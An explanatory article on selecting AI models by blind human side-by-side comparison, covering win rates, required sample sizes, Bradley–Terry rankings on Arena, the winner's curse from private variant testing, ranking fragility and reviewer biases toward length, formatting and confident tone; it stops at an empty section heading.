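# Choosing the best AI model by human side-by-side comparison, with and without an automated judge

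## What does it mean for a person to pick the winning model?

In a side-by-side comparison, a person gives the same prompt to two or more AI models, reads the outputs next to each other, and picks the best one or declares a tie. Developers use this method mostly for large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, because so much of what a chatbot writes has no answer key. It is hard, for example, to write a program that checks whether an apology to an angry customer has the right tone. *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) gives this difficulty as the reason evaluators of open-ended tasks usually resort to having people compare pairs of outputs.

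Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, chose pairwise voting for their website because they saw little hope of getting thousands of strangers to apply the same marking scheme. Almost anyone can say which of two answers they would rather have received. A mark out of ten would carry more information, but one person might give a seven to an answer that another would give a five.

### One selection from start to finish

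Suppose a retailer has four variants of its customer-service assistant. Variant A is the current assistant, B has rewritten instructions, C runs the old instructions on a newer model, and D has both changes. The team takes 60 real messages from its support log: late parcels, refunds, some rants, and a few requests that company policy forbids. Sixty is a reasonable number to start with. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures.

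Every message goes to every variant, which gives 240 stored outputs. Four variants make six possible pairs, so covering each pair on each message takes 360 comparisons, and each variant appears in 180 of them. (A team in a hurry could show all four outputs at once and ask only for the best. That takes 60 decisions, but the team learns nothing about how the losers compare.)

The person comparing the models, called the reviewer, sees a customer's message and two outputs side by side. The software hides which variant wrote each output, which is called blinding. It also randomizes the outputs' sides and the order of the messages, because where or when people see an output can affect their choice. The reviewer answers left, right or tie, and may add a line explaining why. The software saves this answer, called the verdict, with the message, both outputs, their positions and the reviewer's name.

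Once all 360 verdicts are in, the team reveals the variants' names and counts each one's wins. A tie usually counts as half a win. If variant D won 96 comparisons, tied 24 and lost 60, its win rate is (96 + 12) / 180, or 60%. Variant C comes out at 55%, B at 47% and A at 38%, so the team names D the winner. However, a five-point lead over C on 60 prompts is often not statistically meaningful.

Liip, a company that builds chatbots for organisations, describes a similar tool that compares only two configurations at a time. The tool stores both sets of answers, labels them A and B, and reshuffles the labels for each reviewer. Reviewers rate each answer good, neutral or bad and can leave comments, which Liip considers extremely useful because they explain the scores. The results page also shows how much the reviewers agreed. Liip takes low agreement as a sign that the two configurations are close,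 so the team might as well choose by cost or response time. But reviewers could also disagree because half want brevity and half want warmth. In that case, the configurations may be very different, and the team still has to decide which quality it wants.

### The best answer and the best model

A support agent who asks for four drafts and sends the best one is choosing a single message. When a team uses the same kind of comparison to decide which model variant to release, it is predicting how well that variant will write future messages. These decisions are easy to confuse because the reviewer clicks on a preferred draft in both cases.

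Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of its attempts. It has about a 42% chance of succeeding on all three of three attempts, and about a 98% chance of succeeding on at least one. A person who picks the best of three drafts therefore has about a 98% chance of getting a good one, provided they can recognise it. Customers of a released assistant each get a single draft, without anyone choosing the best of several for them.

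The win rate also depends on the mix of prompts. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 and Llama-2-70b-chat on 30 prompts from each of several topics, with another LLM choosing the better answer. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on programming small games in Python and 53% on film recommendations. If a team's 60 prompts over-represent one kind of request, the margin it measures will differ from the one its customers experience, and it may well pick the wrong winner among closely matched variants.

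A release decision also has to allow for a single error serious enough to rule a variant out. Variant D could write the nicer reply 59 times and on the sixtieth promise a refund that the retailer does not offer. In the win rate, that is just one lost comparison. In *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026), an engineer on a clinical speech product makes a similar point, that one wrong word can undo an entire clinical report. So the team may have good reason to release C even though D won more comparisons.

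### Who does the choosing

Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners who build products on top of existing LLMs, in fields from law to education. Twelve began with their own informal "vibe checks", 15 worked with domain experts, and 17 collected feedback from users. Only three used an LLM as an evaluator. The interviews took place between February and May 2025, and the last figure in particular may have changed since.

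In the simplest case, a single developer tries out models and forms an opinion. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) studied this habit, which it calls "vibe-testing". Of the 51 volunteers surveyed, 82% said they had done it. The volunteers were recruited on social media and were overwhelmingly technical, so this figure is weak evidence about ordinary users. Their most common methods were trying tasks from their own work and comparing outputs side by side. When judging the outputs, 92% looked at correctness, 59% at clarity and 41% at how well the answer fitted their way of working. The researchers also collected 40 public comparisons from blogs, forums and video reviews, to see what people do as well as what they report.

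Itzhak and colleagues used this material to define vibe-testing in two parts. A vibe-tester personalises the input, by choosing which tasks to try and how to phrase them, and the criteria for judging the output. Either part can change the winner. To show this, they took 100 short programming problems, had an LLM rewrite them to suit four invented users, and had LLMs choose between two OpenAI models from each user's point of view. For a beginner, the larger model, GPT-5.1, won 3% of comparisons on the original problems and 77% on the rewritten ones. Neutral rewording raised its win rate only to 6%. For an advanced developer, the rewriting cut GPT-5.1's win rate from 91% to 58%.

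Those huge swings call for some caution, because the rewriting changed the length and constraints of the prompts along with their style. When the researchers asked people to check the LLM's choices on rewritten prompts, the results were also inconclusive. Still, the question "which model is better?" is incomplete until someone specifies for whom and on what prompts.

Vibe-testing is fast and covers exactly the cases the tester cares about, but it usually leaves no record for a colleague to examine. Testers can fix this by writing down their scores. One of van der Maden and colleagues' interviewees, who was building a creative writing assistant, ran the same kind of prompt for different characters, read the lines aloud and scored each out of ten in a large spreadsheet. The interviewee still called the result "based on vibes", but someone else could open the spreadsheet and dispute the scores.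 Van der Maden and colleagues see such informal checks as a necessary adaptation to unpredictable systems and want to support them, not replace them. Some interviewees were more critical, and one described their team's practice as "not at all scientific".

A panel of experts brings knowledge the developer lacks. Lawyers can tell when a confidently worded paragraph misstates the law. In one project that van der Maden and colleagues describe, interior designers scored the output of a retail product. Experts and developers can also judge the same output differently. One interviewee recalled test sessions in which the engineers were sure they had spotted a bug while the user was delighted with what the assistant had done.

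Paid raters are people a company hires to compare outputs according to written instructions. The company can collect several independent verdicts on each pair, which a busy expert panel rarely has time to give. Anthropic considers structured grading by trained raters a gold standard for quality, but warns that it is expensive and slow, and that someone has to reconcile the raters when they disagree.

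Finally, a team can ask the public. The best-known site for this is Arena, where anyone can compare models. It began as a PhD research experiment at the University of California, Berkeley, and opened in spring 2023 as Chatbot Arena. Zheng and colleagues reported about 4,700 votes on nine models after the first week. The site was later renamed LMArena, became a company in 2025, and shortened its name to Arena in January 2026. By the end of June 2026, Arena had counted more than 82 million votes and more than 10 million monthly users.

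On Arena, a visitor types any prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes on them. The site then reveals the names and draws new models for the next reply, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*. Visitors can also compare named models, but only blind votes count towards the public ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Arena turns the votes into a strength score for each model with a statistical method called Bradley–Terry.

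Unlike in the retailer's test, Arena's voters bring their own prompts, so the ranking shows what Arena's visitors prefer on whatever they happen to ask. Chiang and colleagues expected those visitors to be mainly hobbyists and researchers, so few of them are customers waiting for a parcel.

AI companies also use Arena to choose between models. They can enter unreleased variants under codenames. LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, set out a policy of keeping an anonymous model in the comparisons until it has enough votes for a stable rating. Since September 2025 Arena has also sold evaluations to model developers, so its customers include companies whose models it ranks. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) put the annualised revenue from the evaluation service at $100 million.

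### The automated alternatives

An LLM judge is a large language model that reads the prompt and the outputs and picks the better output. Its instructions can be a single sentence or a detailed marking scheme, and it can give reasons for its choice. Because a judge may favour whichever output comes first, Itzhak and colleagues ran every comparison twice with the order swapped, and used the judge's stated confidence to decide when the two results conflicted. Anthropic suggests using a separate judge for each quality being assessed, and letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks enough information.

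A reward model has the narrower job of giving any output a score. Engineers train it on many past human choices so that the outputs people preferred tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. Developers mostly use reward models to train chatbots, but one can also rank the retailer's 240 outputs in moments. Its scores usually come without an explanation. They also reflect the tastes of the people who made the original choices, who may have had nothing to do with customer service.

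An aggregator combines several verdicts into one decision, or several outputs into one answer. A simple example is a majority vote among three judges. Itzhak and colleagues used a two-step rule. If only one of two programs passed the tests, it won. Otherwise, they weighted the judge's verdicts by what the imagined user cared about. An aggregator that merges outputs doesn't pick a winner. For example, a model that reads all four replies and writes a fifth may help the customer, but it doesn't identify the best of the four. Strictly speaking, the retailer's team also used an aggregator when it added up wins and counted each tie as half a win. Human-only selection still needs a counting rule, but it uses no automated verdicts about which output is better.

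Teams leave out the automated judge for several reasons. The task may be a matter of taste. Van der Maden and colleagues mention Google's NotebookLM team, which wanted to know whether AI-generated podcasts were entertaining and found even humour hard to assess because it depends so much on context. Teams may also need someone to be accountable. If variant D insults a customer, a manager will want to hear from a person who read the outputs and chose that variant. Some people distrust LLM judges. One of the 19 interviewees rejected them as a "black box" whose verdicts nobody could trace. Another used an LLM only to point out specific strengths and weaknesses in each output, then made the decision alone.

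The main reason to automate the judging is to save time. The graduate students who served as experts for Chiang and colleagues needed three to five minutes per comparison, including fact-checking. At that pace, one reviewer would need 18 to 30 hours for the retailer's 360 comparisons, and would have to repeat the work after the next change to the instructions. An LLM judge could redo the whole set after every edit. Anthropic's developer documentation recommends many automatically graded questions over fewer human-graded ones, even if each automatic grade is a little less reliable.

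That advice is sound if the judge's mistakes are random, because random mistakes tend to cancel out over many questions. It fails if the judge consistently prefers, say, long answers, because using more questions would then only measure that preference more precisely. This is presumably why Anthropic's guide also recommends calibrating LLM judges against human experts.

### Four tests for any method

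The most important test of any selection method, human or automated, is whether it favours the better model. For the retailer, the better model is the one that gives customers correct and useful replies, and a reviewer's preference is only evidence of that. A reviewer who doesn't know the refund policy may well pick the friendlier of two replies even when it is wrong.

The result should also be stable. D should still win if the team draws 60 other messages from the log, brings in a different reviewer or generates the outputs again. If the winner changes each time, the team has learned that its variants are hard to tell apart, which is useful to know but doesn't justify declaring one of them the best.

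Someone outside the team should also be able to check the choice. With the retailer's 360 saved verdicts, a sceptic can recount the wins, reread the outputs and look for a reviewer who always chose the output on the left. None of this is possible if a developer tried all four variants one afternoon, liked D and kept no record.

The last thing to check is whether the reviewer, an automated judge or a developer could distort the outcome. The reviewer may have written one of the variants and recognise its phrasing despite the blinding. An LLM judge may come from the same company as one of the models being compared. A developer can enter many variants in a public ranking and publicise only the one that did well.

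A method can pass some of these tests and fail others. For example, a judge that always picks the longer reply would be very stable, and anyone could check its verdicts by counting words, but it could still choose the worst of the four assistants for the retailer's customers.

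## How many comparisons does it take to name a winner?

Suppose the retailer drops variants A and B and compares only C and D, on 50 new messages. The reviewer prefers D 29 times and C 21 times, with no ties, so D's win rate is 58%. This is weak evidence that D is better, because if C and D were equally good, one of them would still win 29 or more of the 50 comparisons about a third of the time by chance.

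The standard error expresses how far a measured win rate typically lies from the one the team would get with endless comparisons. For a win rate p measured over n comparisons, the formula is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.58 and n = 50, the standard error is about 7 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 44% to 72%. (If the team repeated the test many times, about 95% of the intervals it calculated this way would contain the true win rate.) This interval includes 50%, so the team can't rule out that the variants are equal, or even that C is slightly better. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many comparisons, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of n.

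### Choosing the number in advance

A team can work out before the test how many comparisons it needs. It first decides how small a difference it cares about, and then how likely the test should be to detect a difference of that size. Statisticians call this likelihood the test's power, and 80% is a common choice. If p is the true win rate, the number of comparisons is roughly:

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p × (1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

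The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the variants are equal, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. The formula gives about 190 comparisons for a true win rate of 60% and about 780 for 55%.

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, uses a simpler formula for 90% power, n ≈ 2.63 / δ², where δ is the distance between the true win rate and 50%. Both formulas show how quickly the cost rises as models get closer:

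| True win rate | Comparisons for 80% power | Comparisons for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 47 | 66 |
| 60% | 190 | 260 |
| 55% | 780 | 1,050 |
| 52% | 4,900 | 6,600 |
| 51% | 19,600 | 26,300 |

By this standard, the retailer's original test was too small. Each variant appeared in 180 comparisons, but only 60 were between C and D. With 60, the team would detect a true 60% win rate only about one time in three.

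The 180 comparisons also gave less information than 180 independent ones would have, because each variant wrote one reply per message and that reply appeared in three comparisons. If D wrote a bad reply to one message, it probably lost all three. Similarly, if ten reviewers compare the same 60 pairs of replies, the team gets 600 verdicts but still has only 60 messages. The extra reviewers average out individual tastes but can't show how the variants handle messages outside the sample. Lee points out that this kind of dependence can only make a difference harder to detect.

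Many pairs of models take few comparisons to tell apart. Among pairs with at least 200 decisive votes on Chatbot Arena, Lee found that the preferred model's win rate was a median of 32 points above 50%, a margin that takes only 26 comparisons to detect. But 17.6% of the pairs had a margin of 10 points or less and needed at least 260 comparisons. For code generation, 41% of pairs were that close. A team choosing between its own variants will probably face a close pair too, since the variants often share the same underlying model.

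Lee suggests a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive comparisons to estimate the margin. In one worked example, a model wins 56% of 50 pilot comparisons, and the formula then gives about 731 as the number needed. The example shows that naming a winner can take hundreds of comparisons, but the exact figure is unreliable because a pilot of 50 has a standard error of seven percentage points. The true margin could easily be zero or twice as large.

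A team can get by with fewer comparisons if the difference between two models is concentrated in a few kinds of prompt. It can find those kinds with a small first round and use its remaining comparisons on them. Lee proves that when the difference is spread evenly over many kinds of prompt, no way of distributing the comparisons among them helps much. Carefully written test questions can also make differences easier to see, but they still need to match the mix of requests that customers send.

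### Ties and inconclusive results

Suppose that in 100 comparisons D wins 35, loses 25 and ties 40. If each tie counts as half a win, D's win rate is 55%. If the team drops the ties, D wins 58% of the remaining 60 comparisons. The second figure is higher, but its standard error is also larger, at 6.4 points instead of 3.8. (The usual standard error formula doesn't work for half-wins and would give 5 instead of 3.8.) Either way, D's lead over 50% is about 1.3 standard errors, which is too small to declare a winner. Ties therefore add almost no evidence about which variant is better.

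Ties make the evaluation take longer. If 40% of comparisons end in a tie, the team needs about 320 comparisons to collect 190 decisive ones. Lee drops ties and calls the resulting numbers a best case, and finds that ties are most common between closely matched models, where decisive verdicts are most needed. Ties are still worth reporting, because a 40% tie rate means the reviewer often sees no difference between C and D.

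An inconclusive test doesn't show that two variants are equally good. Lee argues that such results often mean the test was too small. If the retailer wants to claim that C and D are equivalent, it should first define equivalence, for example as a true win rate between 48% and 52%. Even if the measured win rate were exactly 50%, the team would need about 2,400 decisive comparisons for the 95% interval to fit inside that range.

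### Turning votes into scores

In the retailer's original test, every variant was compared with every other variant equally often, so the win rates were directly comparable. On a public site like Arena, the set of models changes over time and some models face much stronger opponents than others, so a 60% win rate against the best models is more impressive than the same rate against the worst.

The Bradley–Terry model deals with this by giving every model a single strength score, so that the gap between two scores predicts how often one beats the other. On the scale that Arena uses, borrowed from the Elo system for rating chess players, the formula is:

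chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 10 points gives about 51.4%, 50 points gives 57.1%, 100 points gives 64.0% and 400 points gives 90.9%.

A program adjusts the scores until they make the recorded votes as probable as possible. The formula then predicts the same number of wins for each model as it actually had. Adding 100 points to every score would not change any prediction, so someone has to fix one model's score by hand. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) examined a version in which Arena had fixed Mixtral 8x7B at 1,114. Arena also counted each win as two wins and each tie as one win and one loss, so a tie was worth half a win.

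A single score per model can't represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so the retailer should look at the head-to-head results as well as the scores.

*Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) compared Bradley–Terry with three other ways of ranking models from the same votes. Elo updates both models' scores after every match, so the final scores depend on the order of the matches and on a setting that controls how far each result moves a score. Glicko extends Elo by tracking how uncertain each score is. The Markov chain method simulates random moves from model to model, usually towards the winner of a match, and ranks the models by how much time the simulation spends at each one.

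On about 245,000 Arena votes, in which some models appeared 30 times as often as others, Elo best predicted matches it hadn't been fitted to, scoring 0.90 out of 1. Glicko scored 0.88, Bradley–Terry 0.82 and the Markov chain 0.77. When model A usually beat B and B usually beat C, Bradley–Terry was the most likely of the four methods to rank them in that order, doing so 77% of the time, compared with 68% for Elo.

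Daynauth and colleagues nevertheless advise against Elo, because its rankings stayed unstable even after they averaged over more than 1,000 shuffles of the match order. They recommend Glicko for large, uneven datasets and Bradley–Terry for most others. Arena began with Elo and switched to Bradley–Terry in December 2023. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024), in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, explain that a score updated after each match keeps fluctuating. This helps if the models or voters keep changing, but it makes a stable ranking harder to get. LMArena has since published its ranking code, which reweights the votes to treat models with fewer matches fairly.

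The choice of ranking method hardly matters for the retailer. Daynauth and colleagues also tested a dataset in which 11 models each had about 500 matches, and all four methods produced nearly the same ranking as plain win rates.

### How to read the top of a ranking

On 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first in the text ranking of Arena (2026), which covered 427 models and 9.2 million votes. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly digest, lists the same scores with their 95% intervals. The last column applies the Bradley–Terry formula to them:

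| Rank | Model | Score | Votes | Leader's predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1527 ± 10 | 4,255 | – |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1520 ± 5 | 28,856 | 51.0% |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | 1512 ± 8 | 5,611 | 52.2% |
| 4 | Muse Wonder | 1512 ± 6 | 17,102 | 52.2% |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1507 ± 6 | 18,959 | 52.9% |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1501 ± 4 | 64,030 | 53.7% |

Arena also publishes a "rank spread" for each model. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose entire interval lies above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own. Carbon's interval starts at 1517, and those of Argon, Neon and Muse Wonder all reach above that. Under these rules, Carbon could rank anywhere from first to fourth.

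The rule is cautious because it assumes the worst luck for one model and the best luck for all the others at once. For a single pair of models, adding the squares of the two margins of error and taking the square root gives a more accurate combined margin. For Carbon and Muse Wonder, this is about 12 points, less than the 15-point gap between them, so Carbon is probably ahead. For Carbon and Argon, it is about 11 points, more than their 7-point gap, so the top two models are effectively tied.

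Even if the 7-point difference were real, Carbon would win only about two more comparisons than it lost out of every hundred. Confirming that difference in a direct test would take almost 20,000 comparisons. A business choosing between the two could reasonably look at the price instead. Arena lists a median cost per task of 5 cents for Carbon and 3 cents for Argon.

### Why the winner's score is usually too high

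The calculations so far apply when the team chose which models to compare before it saw any results. Picking the best of several variants creates a further problem. Suppose a developer makes ten identical variants and compares each of them 100 times with a baseline that is just as good. Each variant's true win rate is 50%, and its measured win rate has a standard error of five points. By chance, some of the measured rates will be above 50% and some below.

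The highest of ten such results is, on average, 1.54 standard errors above 50%, which is 50 + 1.54 × 5, or about 57.7%. There is a 25% chance that at least one of the ten variants wins 60 or more of its 100 comparisons. The developer would then announce a win rate of at least 60% for a variant that is no better than the baseline, an error statisticians call the winner's curse.

To see why this happens, suppose each variant has a 10% chance of beating a particular result. The best of ten variants fails to beat it only if all ten fail. The chance of that is 0.9 to the power of ten, or about 35%, so the best variant beats it about 65% of the time. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) prove the general version in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. If F is the chance that one result falls at or below some level, the chance that the best of N results does so is F to the power of N, which is smaller than F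 whenever F lies between zero and one. The best of two or more results is therefore higher on average than a single result, as long as there is some randomness.

The effect grows with the number of variants and shrinks with the number of comparisons. With two identical variants and 100 comparisons each, the higher-scoring one averages 52.8%. With 50 variants and the same number of comparisons each, the highest-scoring one averages 61.2%. With ten variants and 1,000 comparisons each, it averages 52.4%.

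In practice, variants usually do differ, so choosing the one with the best result is still sensible. However, the winner's score tends to overstate its true win rate. If the variants' true win rates vary about as much as the sampling noise, only about half of the winner's measured lead over the average variant is real.

The remedy is to compare the winning variant, unchanged, with the baseline again on new prompts. In the example with ten identical variants, the new win rate would average 50%, because luck in the first round doesn't affect the second. The developer should report only this second result. It should also fix the number of comparisons beforehand, because stopping as soon as the variant is ahead would bias the result in its favour again. The retailer could run this test on a few hundred unused messages from its support log.

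New leaders on Arena's tables often lose points after reaching the top. This fits the winner's curse, because a model that has just taken the lead with few votes is more likely to have scored too high by chance than too low. In mid-November 2026, IT之家 reported that Claude Fable 5.2 led the front-end development ranking with 1838 ± 21 points from 1,215 votes. Two weeks later it had 1822 ± 15 from 2,159 votes. Gemini 4 Argon led the text ranking in October with 1525 ± 9, according to IT之家, and had slipped to 1520 by late November. Both drops are within the margins of error, so neither is conclusive alone.

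### Private testing on Arena

Singh and colleagues argue that the winner's curse has distorted Arena's public ranking. Developers could test many private variants of a model and publish only the best result. Between January and March 2025, the researchers collected 5,864 battles from the site, in which they asked the anonymous models who had made them. They identified 27 private variants from Meta and ten from Google on the main leaderboard. Meta's variants all appeared in the run-up to the release of Llama 4, and the version of Llama 4 entered in Arena was tuned for human preference.

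To estimate the benefit, the researchers simulated a developer that tests several variants and keeps the one with the highest score. They report a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in their summary, but about 50 points from 20 in the body of the paper. In a live test in March 2025, they entered the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

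Arena replied that the simulation had little to do with its site. It said the original plot came from drawing random numbers around 1200 with an arbitrary spread, and that a larger spread would have produced a larger gain. In Arena's own simulation, the gain was about 11 points after 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. Arena also pointed out that the identical models' intervals overlapped, so their scores were consistent with a single true value.

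Arena is right about how much luck can raise the top score. A model with about 4,300 votes currently has an interval of ±10 points, which implies a standard error of about six points at 3,000 votes. The best of 50 identical variants would then score roughly 14 points too high, which is close to Arena's figure and far below 100. The live test is also consistent with this, because a 17-point gap is ordinary when each score has a margin of about 20 points.

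But that doesn't settle the dispute, because a few points can matter a lot when the top ten models are only 26 points apart. The larger gains in Singh and colleagues' simulation came mostly from real differences between variants. Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, treats those differences as harmless because one purpose of a benchmark is to help developers find their best model. That is reasonable if every developer makes equal use of private testing, but otherwise the ranking partly measures how many variants each company tried. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic labs. Arena says that its policy has been public since March 2024, that any developer can take part, and that it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which enters its own models on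 Arena, and Arena depends on the companies it ranks.

In its reply, Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as "provisional" until that model collected 2,000 fresh votes. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, goes further and treats the score of any model with pre-release votes as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A developer that wants a score listed before the public release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model, and Arena removes the score if the released model differs. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models.

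New votes are the right way to correct the bias, but they correct it faster if the old votes no longer count. If a model keeps 3,000 votes from the private round and adds 2,000 new ones, 60% of the original bias remains, so an 11-point advantage shrinks to about 7. Singh and colleagues had asked for stricter rules, including publishing every private result and limiting developers to, say, three variants at a time. Arena's policy still lets developers test multiple variants, withdraw them and receive the results privately.

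### When two votes decide first place

Huang and colleagues studied the same fragility by asking how few votes someone would have to remove from a ranking to change the model in first place. Testing every combination would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and recalculated the scores exactly.

Removing just two votes from a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes made the top two models, both preview versions of GPT-4, swap places. In those two votes, one of the GPT-4 versions had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. A loss to a much weaker opponent lowers a model's Bradley–Terry score more than a loss to an equal, because the formula predicts a win against the weaker opponent.

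MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, was much more robust. Replacing GPT-4 with Claude-v1 at the top required removing 92 of the 3,355 human verdicts, or 2.7%. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because the questions were designed to separate models and experts judged the answers. They also found that closely scored pairs were the easiest to flip. MT-Bench had only six models, so it was less likely to include such a pair.

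The Arena result is less alarming than it sounds, because Huang and colleagues searched for the most damaging votes. Losing two votes at random would almost never have the same effect. The scores barely moved when the chosen votes were removed. The experiment shows that the two models were practically tied, so it made little sense to call one of them the best. Bradley–Terry rankings of sports teams can be just as fragile. In a dataset of 109,892 NBA games, removing 17 changed the top team.

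Replacing people with an LLM judge didn't reliably make the ranking more robust. The LLM-based ranking was slightly more robust than the human one on Chatbot Arena questions, where removing 9 of 49,938 LLM verdicts changed the winner. It was less robust than the human one on MT-Bench, where removing 40 of 2,400 was enough. A team can use a judge's verdicts to supplement a small set of human ones, but more verdicts can't create a clear winner between two models that are almost equally good.

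To make rankings more reliable, Huang and colleagues recommend asking voters how confident they are, filtering out prompts that don't separate the models, and checking the quality of the votes. Quality checks also matter because some votes may be dishonest. They cite an experiment showing that adding a few hundred rigged votes to 1.7 million real ones could significantly change Chatbot Arena's top rankings.

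## What sways people when they compare two answers?

Human reviewers, like LLM judges, can share a preference, such as for longer replies, that extra comparisons won't cancel out. If variant D beats C because its replies are longer, the result is misleading only if the extra words don't help the customer.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) attributes such biases to the shortcuts people take on tedious tasks. A reviewer can see at a glance that an answer is fluent and detailed, but checking whether it is true may take several minutes.

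### Length and formatting

Length has the best-documented effect. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, runs a chat app that sometimes shows users two answers from unnamed models and asks which they prefer. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won only 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. (A token is a word or part of a word, so 2,000 tokens is several pages.)

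People don't always prefer longer answers, though. Hosking and colleagues found that ratings rose with length only until the answers became repetitive. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied votes on chatbots that search the web. Length affected votes less than half as much on simple factual questions as on all questions together.

Formatting matters too. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini ranked low, and they often sent Scale AI plain text when other models used headings and bold type. When Scale AI corrected for formatting, o3 rose from ninth place to fifth. Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects that users took the wait as a sign of careful thought, but the slower models may have been better in ways that its analysis didn't account for.

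Cheerful answers also tend to win. Arena had an LLM label the tone of answers on its site, and "very positive" answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. In 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that wrote long answers full of emojis. It ranked second, while the version Meta released ranked 32nd (Goedecke, *Why are model arena leaderboards dominated by slop?*).

### How Arena corrects for style

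LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a correction called style control. It adds the differences in style between the two answers to the Bradley–Terry model. With length as the only style feature, the formula is:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + c × d))

Here a and b are the models' strengths, d is the difference in length, and c is the weight that voters give to length. To calculate d, LMSYS divides the difference between the two lengths by their sum, so that 500 and 520 tokens count as nearly equal but 20 and 40 don't. It then rescales the result to make different features comparable. The full version has similar terms for headings, bold text and lists. LMSYS fits the strengths and weights to the votes by logistic regression, a standard way to estimate how several factors together affect a yes-or-no outcome.

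Suppose A and B are equally strong, but A's answers are one unit longer on the rescaled measure. LMSYS estimated the weight of length at 0.249. Since a − b is zero, A's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + e^−0.249), or about 56%. Ordinary Bradley–Terry scores would put A about 43 points ahead, more than the gap between first and tenth place on Arena's text ranking in November 2026.

Style control can remove this false lead if the lengths vary enough. If A and B win equally often when their answers are the same length, the regression attributes A's other wins to length and gives the two models equal strengths. But if A's answers are always one unit longer, the votes between A and B can't show whether A wins because its answers are longer or because they are better. The regression then has to estimate the weight of length from votes on other models. A retailer with only two variants has no such votes,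 so it would do better to tell D to write shorter replies and run the comparison again.

Length mattered far more than formatting. Lists had a weight of 0.111 when LMSYS corrected for formatting alone, but 0.031 when it also corrected for length, presumably because answers with lists also tend to be long. Correcting for both moved GPT-4o-mini from sixth place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from sixth to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus climbed from 16th to tenth. On Scale AI's ranking, a similar correction that also included loading time dropped Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth.

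One objection to style control is that good presentation is part of quality. Four numbered steps for returning a parcel are easier to follow than the same steps buried in a paragraph. Style control removes the average advantage of longer or more formatted answers, whether or not the length or formatting helps the reader. LMSYS acknowledges this problem, noting that explaining the reasoning may make an answer both longer and better. If D's replies are longer because D also answers the customer's second question, the correction will penalise D for being thorough.

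The correction also uses the same weight for every kind of prompt. In August 2025, Arena announced in its *Leaderboard Changelog* that the search ranking would again use ordinary Bradley–Terry scores by default, because style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat.

A style-controlled score therefore estimates how people would vote if every answer had the same length and formatting. It doesn't measure substance alone, and customers will see the replies in their original style. If the retailer has enough votes, it can calculate the score both with and without the style correction. If D leads only on the uncorrected score, someone should read D's longer replies and decide whether the additional text is useful.

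### Confident tone

Hosking and colleagues tested what a confident tone does to people's ability to spot errors. They gave five models tasks such as summarising news articles and answering how-to questions. In some cases, they added a hidden instruction to sound authoritative and persuasive, or to sound cautious and unsure. (Two further instructions varied how complex the language was.) Crowd workers, who didn't see these instructions, marked the errors in each answer. The researchers then checked a sample of 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates:

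| Tone of the answers | Factual errors according to crowd workers | Factual errors according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers contained the most errors, but crowd workers reported the fewest errors in them. The workers reported more than half the error rate that the researchers found for cautious answers, about a fifth of it for normal answers and less than a tenth for assertive ones.

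The exact figures are uncertain because the 300 answers were split among five versions of the instructions, with only about 60 for each. With samples that small, the difference between cautious and assertive answers is probably real, but the difference between normal and assertive ones could be chance. The researchers also had a hypothesis to test, and they admit that their own ratings weren't strictly unbiased. The models are long obsolete, so the error rates don't apply to current ones, but people may still be as easily impressed by a confident tone.

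Hosking and colleagues also found a partial remedy. When raters had to check an answer for specific errors before giving it an overall score, their scores were more closely related to those errors. The retailer could ask its reviewers to compare each reply with the refund policy first and choose a winner afterwards. (Reviewers also miss errors for other reasons, which the next section covers.)

### Visible citations

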